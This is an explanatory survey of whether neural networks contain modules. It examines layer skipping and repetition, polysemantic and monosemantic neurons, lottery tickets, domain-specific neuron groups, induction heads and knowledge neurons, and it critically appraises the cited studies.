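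This looks more like a few broad stages than a row of small circuits. Ng's follow-up suggests why the long middle stage still works after rerouting. In Qwen3.5-27B, between about layers 10 and 50, an English sentence and its Chinese translation produced more similar activity than two English sentences on different subjects. If the middle layers all represent information in much the same format, a late one can feed an earlier one with little disruption. However, Ng compared only four sentences.

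Repetition can also help outside the middle layers. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found that duplicating the attention parts of the initial layers once or twice often improved performance considerably. They didn't duplicate whole layers, which may explain why their result differs from the damage that others found near the input. The result suggests that a layer is not always the right unit to test, since its attention and feed-forward parts can respond differently.

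### Choosing layers for each question

If layers were reusable parts, a model might do best with a different sequence of them for each question. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) searched separately for each question, trying sequences that skipped some layers and repeated others. They found a shorter sequence that still gave the right answer for more than 75% of the questions a model had answered correctly, and a sequence that corrected the answer for more than 60% of those it had got wrong.

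The second figure is weaker than it sounds because the search checked each attempt against the right answer. On ARC-Easy, a set of mostly four-option science questions, all six models in the comparison reached exactly 95.8%, whatever their starting scores. One Llama model had started at 27.8%, close to chance. Eleven blind guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer about 96% of the time, so much of the improvement on such questions could come from having many attempts.

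A usable method has to choose the sequence without knowing the answer. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in a later paper also called *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, trained a small network called PoLar to do this. PoLar takes the question as input, divides the layers into segments of up to four layers, and marks each segment to be skipped, kept or repeated. On maths problems at five levels of difficulty, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 35.1% with PoLar's first choice of sequence, compared with 32.8% for one ordinary sampled answer. When a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was correct, the scores were 51.2% and 43.8%.

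Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the study on six models. The search results mostly held up, in that repeating layers helped more than skipping them and combining the two helped most. However, PoLar's advantage did not hold up. On two of the Qwen models, it came from fixing answers that the original prompt had left in an unusable format, and using one fixed layer sequence for every question fixed them better. With a prompt that prevented the formatting problem, the trained chooser always ranked the ordinary layer order first. On two other models, including Llama-3.2-3B, the format was fine, but the researchers could not reproduce the reported gains and have no explanation for the difference.

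The lengths of the segments in the successful sequences depend more on the search than on the network, so they are a poor guide to where a network naturally divides. Li and colleagues reported that 57.7% of the segments consisted of a single layer, which would count against larger units. With a different search, Westerhoff and colleagues got only 21% to 38% on five of their six models. Running the original search on the original selection of problems gave 70% to 81%, probably because that search allowed changes to several layers at once only as its first move.

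The corrections also don't seem to come from activating a missing skill. In sequences with several edits, undoing one edit broke the correction 45% to 67% of the time, depending on the model. When Westerhoff and colleagues shuffled the answer options on the multiple-choice exam, the sequences that had fixed wrong answers did worse than the unmodified model. These sequences had mostly been shifting the output towards a particular letter.

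### Redundancy between blocks, order within them

Better evidence for blocks as units comes from models whose training encouraged blocks to form. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis et al., 2026) compared ordinary language models with "depth-grown" ones, which start shallow and become deeper during training as developers duplicate layers in the middle. Both kinds end with the same number of layers, each with its own weights. Running a block of four middle layers again after training as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task, but rarely helped the ordinary models. The first extra pass improved accuracy the most, the second usually brought it to its peak, and further passes often lowered it.

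The block size of four matched the size of the blocks used to grow the models. In the larger grown model, the influence of attention rose and fell in a four-layer cycle, and every fourth layer drew on the output of most of the layers before it. So a block can be a functional unit, but here it resulted from the training schedule. These blocks are hard to place in Salatiello's table because the layers are implicit modules, while their grouping comes partly from training and partly from a designer's choice.

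Kapl and colleagues also trained looped models, which run the same few layers repeatedly. One had four distinct layers and ran them six times, so all six passes used the same weights. Yet swapping its layers did far more damage than swapping layers in the ordinary or the grown model. Passes through a block can thus repeat the same work while the layers inside the block do different work in a fixed order. A looped model with four unshared layers at each end was about as robust to swapping as the ordinary one.

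Results are similarly mixed for transformers that take a table with some labelled rows and predict the labels of the others. Balef and colleagues tested six of these models on 49 classification datasets. Skipping an early layer usually did the most harm, and skipping a middle or late one did little. But the models were considerably more sensitive to swapping layers than language models had been in earlier studies. This could mean that the layers have adapted to a certain order. Another explanation the researchers offer is that a swap disturbs two layers at once and so leaves the model less chance to recover.

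When Balef and colleagues skipped a middle layer and checked the predictions available after each later layer, performance dropped and then recovered. Damage from skipping the first layer was usually permanent. The recovery is direct evidence that middle layers overlap in what they do. It also shows why a harmless deletion is a poor guide to a layer's job, since the layer may contribute a good deal when it is present and later layers make up for it when it is absent.

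They then trained a small tabular model with a single layer that ran six times. It performed almost as well as a version with six different layers while using 20% of the parameters, but a single layer that ran only once did clearly worse. Depth helped here mainly by allowing repeated refinement, whereas in Poggio and colleagues' tree it helps because different levels do different things. Six different layers were therefore unnecessary for these tasks, though the layers of the six-layer version may still have learned different functions. The small models also lagged behind the best tabular models.

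For ordinary language models, the redundancy reading explains more of the evidence within the long middle stretch, where single layers are easy to skip or swap and repeating one layer can bring most of the gain from repeating eight. The unit reading does better at the edges of that stretch, where accuracy collapses at a definite layer. Stronger support for the unit reading would require a double dissociation between blocks, for example between arithmetic and judgements about emotion. Ng's block in GLM-4.7 comes closest, but it was tested by repetition instead of removal, and the test covers only half of the dissociation.

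## Are single neurons and sparse subnetworks modules?

Besides layers, Salatiello lists two other kinds of implicit module: single neurons and winning tickets. Winning tickets are sparse subnetworks that can learn about as well as the whole network. Neurons are as easy to locate as layers, but researchers have long disputed whether each one has a function that a person could describe.

### How a neuron detects a feature

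A feature is a property of the input that a network responds to, such as an edge in a picture or a mention of the Titanic in a text. A neuron's weights can act as a template for a feature. Suppose a neuron takes a three-by-three square of pixels as input, with weights of +1 for the left column, 0 for the middle and −1 for the right. If the left column is bright (1) and the rest is dark (0), the weighted sum is 3. An evenly lit square gives 0, and one that is bright only on the right gives −3, which the usual activation function turns into 0. The neuron therefore detects vertical edges that are brighter on the left. Neurons in later layers combine the outputs of such detectors. Salatiello notes that they tend to respond to textures and patterns, then, in deeper layers, to parts of objects and eventually to whole objects.

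A network's arithmetic doesn't require it to give each feature its own neuron. One proposed reason it might is that the network applies its activation function to each neuron separately. The function can cut off a feature at zero without affecting anything else if that feature has its own neuron, but it distorts a feature spread over several neurons along with anything else those neurons carry.

Researchers kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

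### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has neurons because features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gives the standard account.

Suppose two neurons, whose outputs can be negative, represent three features. Feature A sets the neurons to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's output by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the two products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

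| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three features is recovered perfectly when it occurs alone. When two occur together, they interfere and each is recovered at half strength. When all three occur, they cancel out.

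Whether sharing neurons helps depends on how often features coincide. If three features, A, B and C, are each present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a network that shares neurons among them would make errors when two or more coincide, which happens in about 0.03% of inputs. A network that gave A and B a neuron each and ignored C would make errors whenever C appeared, in 1% of inputs. If each feature were present in half of all inputs, both networks would make errors half the time, and sharing would gain nothing.

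Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in a small trained network. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, the network had to store 400 features in 30 neurons. When many features were present at once, it stored some features in their own neurons and left out the rest. As features became rarer, it stored more of them in the same 30 neurons.

If large networks work this way, single neurons are poor candidates for modules. In the example, neuron 1 responds to all three features, and disabling it damages all three. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders instead. These are separate networks that represent a layer's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once.

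### The case for clean neurons

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread its evidence. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's output. In many current language models, a neuron multiplies two totals, so its output can be clearly negative as well as positive, and the two signs can mean different things. The 90% is therefore a share of poles, not neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and even those neurons could have two main functions, one per pole.

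The figure also depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation the audit includes. A Donald Trump neuron, for instance, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. In smaller samples of only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of poles without arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%. The audit could also count one job as several unrelated ones. This happened with a Titanic neuron because the audit covered only the preceding text, while the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

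Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new functions from old ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so this explanation is more convincing where researchers have followed a neuron through training and seen the steps happen, as Cammarata did with some of the least legible neurons in a retrained InceptionV1.

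If superposition caused the mixtures in the image models, a network with fewer neurons should mix more unrelated things. Cammarata trained an improved version of InceptionV1 at sizes spanning a 300-fold range and found that the smaller networks instead had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. At least 99% of the neurons in the improved network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original, which had the same size and training data.

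Superposition also requires a later part of the network to read the combination. In the example above, that part has to compute −0.5 times neuron 1 plus 0.87 times neuron 2 to recover B. The idea came from a circuit that Cammarata helped find in 2019, which seemed to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that nothing downstream reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure superposition requires. Finding several such circuits would be strong evidence against the new view.

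Reaction to the essay was mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton could be right even if Cammarata is right about neurons, because labeling every neuron would not explain how they work together.

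### Stricter tests

A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), is more systematic. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, for three problems that would have counted against neurons as units of analysis. Single neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, each might respond strongly to things no short description covers, or no description might be precise enough to predict when a neuron will fire.

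For the first test, they kept only the strongest 7.8% of expert neuron activations at each step and set the others to zero, which raised the model's loss by just 2.9%. Next, they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

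AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since random text is seldom about anything similar. A harder test was to disable the neuron and replace its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

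The sparsity result comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked how far it generalises by measuring, across 23 open models, what share of its neurons a model must keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Goodfire tested also looks less sparse, at about 18%, when the count includes the neurons in an expert that always runs. Even when a prediction doesn't need most of a model's neurons, it can still depend on far more of them than a person could follow.

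Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. This removes one reason to prefer autoencoders, though people may not be able to understand a sparse description.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron in the feed-forward part of a transformer adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. To translate that list into words, they used the J-lens, which is based on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026). As Elie explains in *J-space, open models*, the lens is built by nudging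 the residual stream at one layer, recording how the final layer responds, and averaging over many texts. The average shows which tokens a given addition makes more likely.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A high rate would have been evidence against their view. But their standard lets a neuron respond to unrelated inputs as long as its contribution makes sense each time. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. Someone who studied only the texts that activate this neuron could easily record it as having two unrelated functions. The 1% and Cammarata's 90% therefore support related claims without confirming each other.

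Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the same models. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater because every layer has to pass its results through the same limited space. Linsefors argues that superposition in the feed-forward neurons as well would create too much interference.

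### One meaning is not enough for a module

Suppose a neuron responds only to mentions of the Titanic. It is specialised, but it reads from the whole residual stream, and earlier layers have already done most of the processing needed to recognise the ship. It resembles a car's fuel warning light, which has one meaning but relies on a sensor elsewhere to measure the fuel.

If the neuron were a module for knowledge about the Titanic, disabling it should make the model fail on that subject and little else. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually keeps answering correctly about a fact until many neurons have changed. Most of those neurons represent something related to the fact, so a person can follow how the model recalls it, but no single neuron is indispensable. Similarly, the image classifiers in the second section usually lost little accuracy when researchers removed one neuron.

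A neuron can influence behaviour without being necessary for it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap steered models with the outputs of selected neurons about as well as trained steering methods do. This doesn't show that those neurons are modules, which need a distinguishable job and only limited dependence on other parts. On current evidence, most neurons in the models studied meet the first requirement, at least for their strong activations, but few meet the second. Groups of neurons and subspaces that cut across neurons are better candidates for modules.

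### How to find a winning ticket

A winning ticket can run through every layer. The procedure for finding one has five steps:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Prune it by deleting the connections whose trained weights are closest to zero.
4. Rewind the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
5. Retrain the pruned network.

Suppose four weights start at 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and end training at 0.9, −0.05, −0.8 and 0.1. Pruning half of them deletes the second and fourth. The other two go back to 0.3 and 0.2, and training starts again with only those. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) defines the ticket as the starting weights together with the mask, a list of which connections to keep. Researchers often repeat the cycle. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, about 11% are left after ten.

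On small image-recognition tasks, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) found tickets with less than 10–20% of the original network's weights that reached comparable accuracy in a comparable number of training steps. Somewhat larger tickets learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the full network. When Frankle and Carbin gave the pruned networks new random starting weights, the networks no longer matched the original, so the advantage came from the combination of particular connections and starting values.

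### Subnetworks that work without training

Some subnetworks of a random network, called strong lottery tickets, perform well before any weights are trained. One method for finding them, Edge-Popup, gives every connection a score and runs the network with only the highest-scoring connections. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores, not the weights. *Partially Frozen Random Networks Contain Compact Strong Lottery Tickets* (2024) points out that such a network takes up little storage, because a computer can regenerate the random weights from a seed and needs to save only the seed and the mask, which records the connections to keep. *Finding Strong Lottery Ticket Networks with Genetic Algorithms* (2024) describes a search that uses no gradients.

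Proofs that strong tickets exist often rely on adding up subsets of random numbers. Suppose the target weight is 0.62 and the available random values are 0.45, −0.30, 0.81, 0.17 and −0.66. Keeping the first and fourth gives exactly 0.62. Ten random values have 1,024 subsets, and each further value doubles that number, so a fairly small number of values is enough to get very close to any target within range. The survey cites a proof that pruning a random convolutional network can, with high probability, produce an approximation of any convolutional network smaller by a logarithmic factor.

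However, choosing the mask is a form of learning, because the search uses the training data, as ordinary training does, and stores the result as a pattern of kept and deleted connections.

### Do winning tickets belong with the implicit modules?

The best argument for Salatiello's placement is that tickets exist before training, in networks that nobody designed to contain them. The theory suggests that any sufficiently large random network will have them. Salatiello also cites evidence that tickets can generalise across datasets, so they are not merely a by-product of one training run. Salatiello suggests that learning may amount to finding a suitable subnetwork.

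But the theory doesn't show that these subnetworks are modules. A random network large enough to contain a subnetwork for reading digits also contains subnetworks for many other tasks, including ones it will never be used for. Until training or a search selects a subnetwork, nothing in the network distinguishes it as a separate part. Layers and neurons, by contrast, have boundaries in the program code from the start.

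The claim that the ticket is there at the start does not always hold. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite, Roy and Carbin found that in large image classifiers, pruned networks matched the original only if their weights were reset to values from early in training rather than to their starting values. Those tickets depend partly on training, which would place them closer to the emergent row.

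A module does a different job from the other parts of its network, but a lottery ticket does the whole task by itself. Pruning shows that a smaller network would have been enough, which is evidence of redundancy, but it doesn't show that the deleted connections did any other job. The ticket itself may or may not be modular. Calling tickets modules makes more sense when one network contains different subnetworks for different tasks.

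In *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026) looked for task-specific subnetworks in networks trained to steer a simulated agent towards one of several targets, such as a crab, a shell or an octopus. For each target, they froze the weights and learned a mask that removed connections while keeping the network's estimates nearly the same. In a simple grid world, the subnetworks generally did best on their own targets, although the one for blue objects was less consistent. Only about 1.5% of the weights distinguished one task from another, and about 85% of those connected the inputs that specify the target to the next layer. The tasks shared nearly all the rest of the network, which is unsurprising because they differ only in what the agent has to find.

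## Do functional modules form without being designed in?

Training can divide a network into parts with different jobs even when nobody has specified the division. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that in 2019 Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained small, simple recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks, and that the networks developed groups of neurons that were each active during only one task. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues described the image classifiers from the first section, which split into one subnetwork for faces and another for objects. Saha and colleagues later found less consistent divisions in recurrent networks similar to those from 2019. Some separated two tasks neuron by neuron, while others did so only along combinations of neurons.

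In these cases, researchers chose the tasks and trained the networks on them directly. A language model initially learns only to predict the next token. That objective doesn't distinguish texts that require arithmetic from texts that require judging someone's feelings, so a division between those two skills would be more surprising.

### How to find the neurons behind a task

Han, Andreas, Fedorenko and de Varda looked for such a division in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters and no built-in experts. The 46 test tasks cover four domains: language (8 tasks, such as choosing between "stand" and "stands"), formal reasoning (20 tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning (9, such as whether an object floats) and social reasoning (9, such as how someone feels after losing a competition). Neuroscientists associate these domains with different networks in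 the human brain, although they have not tested many of these tasks on people.

Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a question that differ in one detail and have different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Han and colleagues used these pairs for attribution patching, a quick way to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the right answer:

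1. Run the model on both versions and record the output of every feed-forward neuron just before the answer.
2. For each neuron, subtract its output on the second version from its output on the first.
3. Use the gradient to estimate how much a slight increase in the neuron's output would favour the first version's answer over the second's.
4. Multiply the two numbers, and add up the results over all the pairs in the task.

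Suppose a neuron outputs 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit of output raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by 0.4. Its attribution is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. The attribution would be zero if the neuron's output were the same for both words or had no effect on the verb.

Attribution patching scores all the neurons at once by assuming that the effect of changing a neuron is proportional to the size of the change. Swapping one neuron at a time would be more exact, but even the smallest of these models has 1.3 million feed-forward neurons. Because attribution patching is approximate, Han and colleagues followed it with ablations.

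### Four domains in six models

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between each pair of tasks as the number of neurons kept for both tasks divided by the number kept for at least one. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

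As shares of a list, these percentages mean that two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons, and two tasks in different domains share roughly 6%. Random lists would share about 0.1%. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more top neurons than expected by chance, but most of a task's top neurons are not shared even with a typical task in its own domain. A domain looks more like a set of overlapping groups of neurons than a single block.

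In the ablation test, the researchers took the top neurons for one task and disabled them while the model worked on another. They did this by giving each neuron the output it would have had on the other version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not. The results differ considerably between domains:

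| Source of the disabled neurons | Points lost on other tasks in the domain | Points lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore about two thirds of the same-domain pairs, which raises the headline figure. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points. Many of the formal tasks are also closely related, such as addition in digits and addition in words.

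The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. The social neurons mattered more to social tasks than to other tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Disabling neurons from the other domains lowered performance on the social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half the drop from disabling the social neurons.

The results also depend heavily on the method of ablation. Giving a neuron its output from the other version removes its contribution and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons to zero in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within the same domain fell from 19.6 to 8.5 points for language, from 32.9 to 6.2 for formal reasoning, from 14.9 to 3.7 for physical reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.5 for social reasoning. The damage to other domains was below one point in every case, so the neurons are still selective. But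 the model retains most of its ability without them, which makes them weaker candidates for modules than they appear from the 25.9-point figure.

All four groups are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, though each consists of largely different neurons. Only the language group also has many neurons in the early layers. Skipping or repeating whole layers, as in the third section, would therefore disturb several domains at once.

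### Could similar wording explain the groups?

Questions about physics mention objects and materials, and social questions mention people and feelings. A network that responded only to these words might produce the same groups without doing any of the reasoning.

Han and colleagues checked this first with GPT-2, a small older model with 124 million parameters. It answered both versions of a question correctly for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% to 9% of pairs in the other domains, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both versions. Its neurons grouped only weakly, and almost all of that grouping came from the language tasks. The test questions alone are therefore not enough to produce the four groups. But GPT-2 is a limited control for vocabulary, because attribution patching has little to measure when a model barely reacts to the difference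 between two versions.

The researchers also made more useful, direct comparisons by grouping the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of by neurons, using four measures. Agreement with the four domains was 0.12 for shared words, 0.36 for a standard measure of word meaning, 0.39 for a measure of sentence meaning, and 0.04 for Qwen2.5-32B's own representation of its input tokens. All are well below the 0.78 for neurons. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers adjusted for each measure. The effect was much smaller after the adjustment for sentence meaning (0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the others), so similar prompts probably explain part, but not all, of the grouping.

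### What the top 0.1% leaves out

A list of the top 0.1% gives no information about the other 99.9%, so Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with longer and shorter lists. The overlap figures below are averages over the six models, while the accuracy figures come from Qwen2.5-32B and weight each domain equally.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Points lost within domains | Points lost across domains |
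|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The domains are much less distinct with the longest lists, which overlap by 10.2%. Longer lists naturally overlap more, but two random lists of 5% of neurons would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the overlap is real sharing. Disabling a domain's top 5% also seriously harms performance in other domains. The model seems to have specialised neurons in addition to a larger set that many tasks use.

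These tests don't show how the remaining 95% divides up. Minimal pairs can also miss important neurons, because they detect only those whose output differs between the two versions. A neuron that recognises that a verb should come next, for example, goes undetected if both versions need it equally. Overlooking such shared neurons would make the tasks look more separate than they are.

Still, setting the top 5% to zero produced a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-32B, though on just a single question, which asked the model to compare a rubber band left in a hot car with one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons set to zero, the model gave the right physics in faulty grammar. It wrote grammatical sentences with the wrong physics when its physical-reasoning neurons were set to zero instead.

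Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report another separation, between recalling facts and solving linguistic puzzles. Disabling the parts linked to recall lowered recall performance by 15% and reasoning performance by 2%, while disabling the parts linked to reasoning lowered them by 3% and 14%. The test had only 30 questions of each type, so a 15% drop is at most four or five questions. The abstract names three model families, but the experiments described used only Qwen2.5-7B. The claim that recall belongs to earlier layers and reasoning to deeper ones is also doubtful, because the tests consistently linked layers 1, 2 and 18 to reasoning, and layers including 17, 19 and 25 to recall.

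Researchers can also search for modules without choosing the domains beforehand. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) divided the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B into 10, 15 or 20 groups and used language models to describe the texts that activated each one. With 10 groups, one covered programming in general, but with 20, that group split into narrower ones, including one for analysing and debugging code. The number of modules in a network thus depends partly on how many the researchers look for.

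### The induction head

Some emergent parts have a known mechanism as well as a known function. One example is the induction head, a type of attention head. Each transformer layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely.

Take the text "Mira Voss rang. Mira", and treat each word as one token. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

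1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each word's stream a record of the word before it. The stream at "Voss" now also carries the information "comes after Mira".
2. At the second "Mira", the induction head looks for an earlier position with the information "comes after Mira", and finds "Voss".
3. The head copies "Voss" into the stream at the second "Mira", which makes "Voss" a more likely next word.

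The name Mira Voss doesn't need to have appeared in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that the head relies on patterns in the current text, not on those in the training data, so it can repeat arbitrary sequences. The paper also claims more broadly that such heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its parameters.

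In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers disabled all the induction heads in three models that had to learn the pattern in artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little or no difference. This is much stronger evidence that the induction heads are necessary for the task than we have for most single neurons. However, it is only half of a dissociation, because the experiment did not test which other abilities survived.

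Induction heads also appear predictably. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal in-context learning task. They proved that training could change its parameters along only 19 independent directions, and experiments showed that three of these accounted for the appearance of the induction head. The time it took to appear grew roughly with the square of the context length. Nobody specified the head, but the task and the architecture together tightly limited what training could produce.

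### Knowledge neurons

If a model can answer "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin", the fact must be in its parameters somehow. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and proposed in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* that a few feed-forward neurons express each fact.

Dai and colleagues scored each neuron by raising its output from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the probability of the right answer. If the probability is 30% with the neuron at zero and 80% with it at its normal value, the score is 0.5. They did this for several wordings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly for most of them. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, which is partly a product of the method, because they adjusted the cut-off to get an average between two and five.

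Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their output raised it by 31%. These appear to be relative changes, so a probability of 50% would fall to about 35%. The drop is also less impressive than it sounds, because the method picks neurons for their effect on that probability.

Two other findings are more informative. Facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost no neurons (0.09 on average). On new texts from the web, the neurons were also much more active when a text mentioned both halves of a fact than when it mentioned only the first. The neurons for the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence stating it, but weakly to one praising Dublin as a place to visit.

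### Does changing a fact show where it was stored?

Dai and colleagues also edited facts by changing the neurons associated with them, and many later researchers took successful edits as evidence of where a model stores its knowledge. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested that inference on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

Hase and colleagues first located each of 652 facts by causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the model's original activity at a few neighbouring layers at a time. The layers that bring back the right answer carry the information. The researchers then edited each fact at several different layers with ROME, which changes the weights of a single feed-forward layer.

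Edits did not work best where tracing had located the facts, although they should have if the facts were stored there. At layer 6, where people usually apply ROME to this model, the correlation between tracing and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. This may be because an edit can add a new answer to the residual stream without changing the place where the old one came from.

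This experiment undermines one of the main arguments for knowledge neurons, because an edit can succeed in a place that has little to do with where the fact was stored. It does not directly refute them, since it concerns whole layers rather than individual neurons.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, raised a different objection. They applied Dai and colleagues' method to grammar and found equally clear results. In BERT, one neuron stood out for "this" and "that", and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. But it had the same effect on "scattered", which is not a plural word but tends to occur with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to track which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing such neurons also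 rarely changed the model's choice between the right word and the wrong one, doing so in at most 5.2% of cases in the paper's main examples.

Niu and colleagues also checked whether ROME's edits had the consequences that a change in knowledge should have. After one edit, GPT-2 XL gave Rome as the capital of Canada but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, not knowledge. The toothache example is stronger evidence for this than their test of reversed facts, which is a little harsh. One of their examples of failure in that test is that the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", which remains true.

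### Knowledge neurons since 2024

Recent work is divided. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated Dai and colleagues' scoring on 20 prompts in one layer of a language model and found that mostly the same neurons scored highest each time. Eight of them were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, though the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points, the opposite of what we would expect if these neurons stored the answer. The paper argues that they direct the flow of information and that the facts arrive through attention. In BERT, however, different facts had mostly different neurons, so this explanation may not apply to every model.

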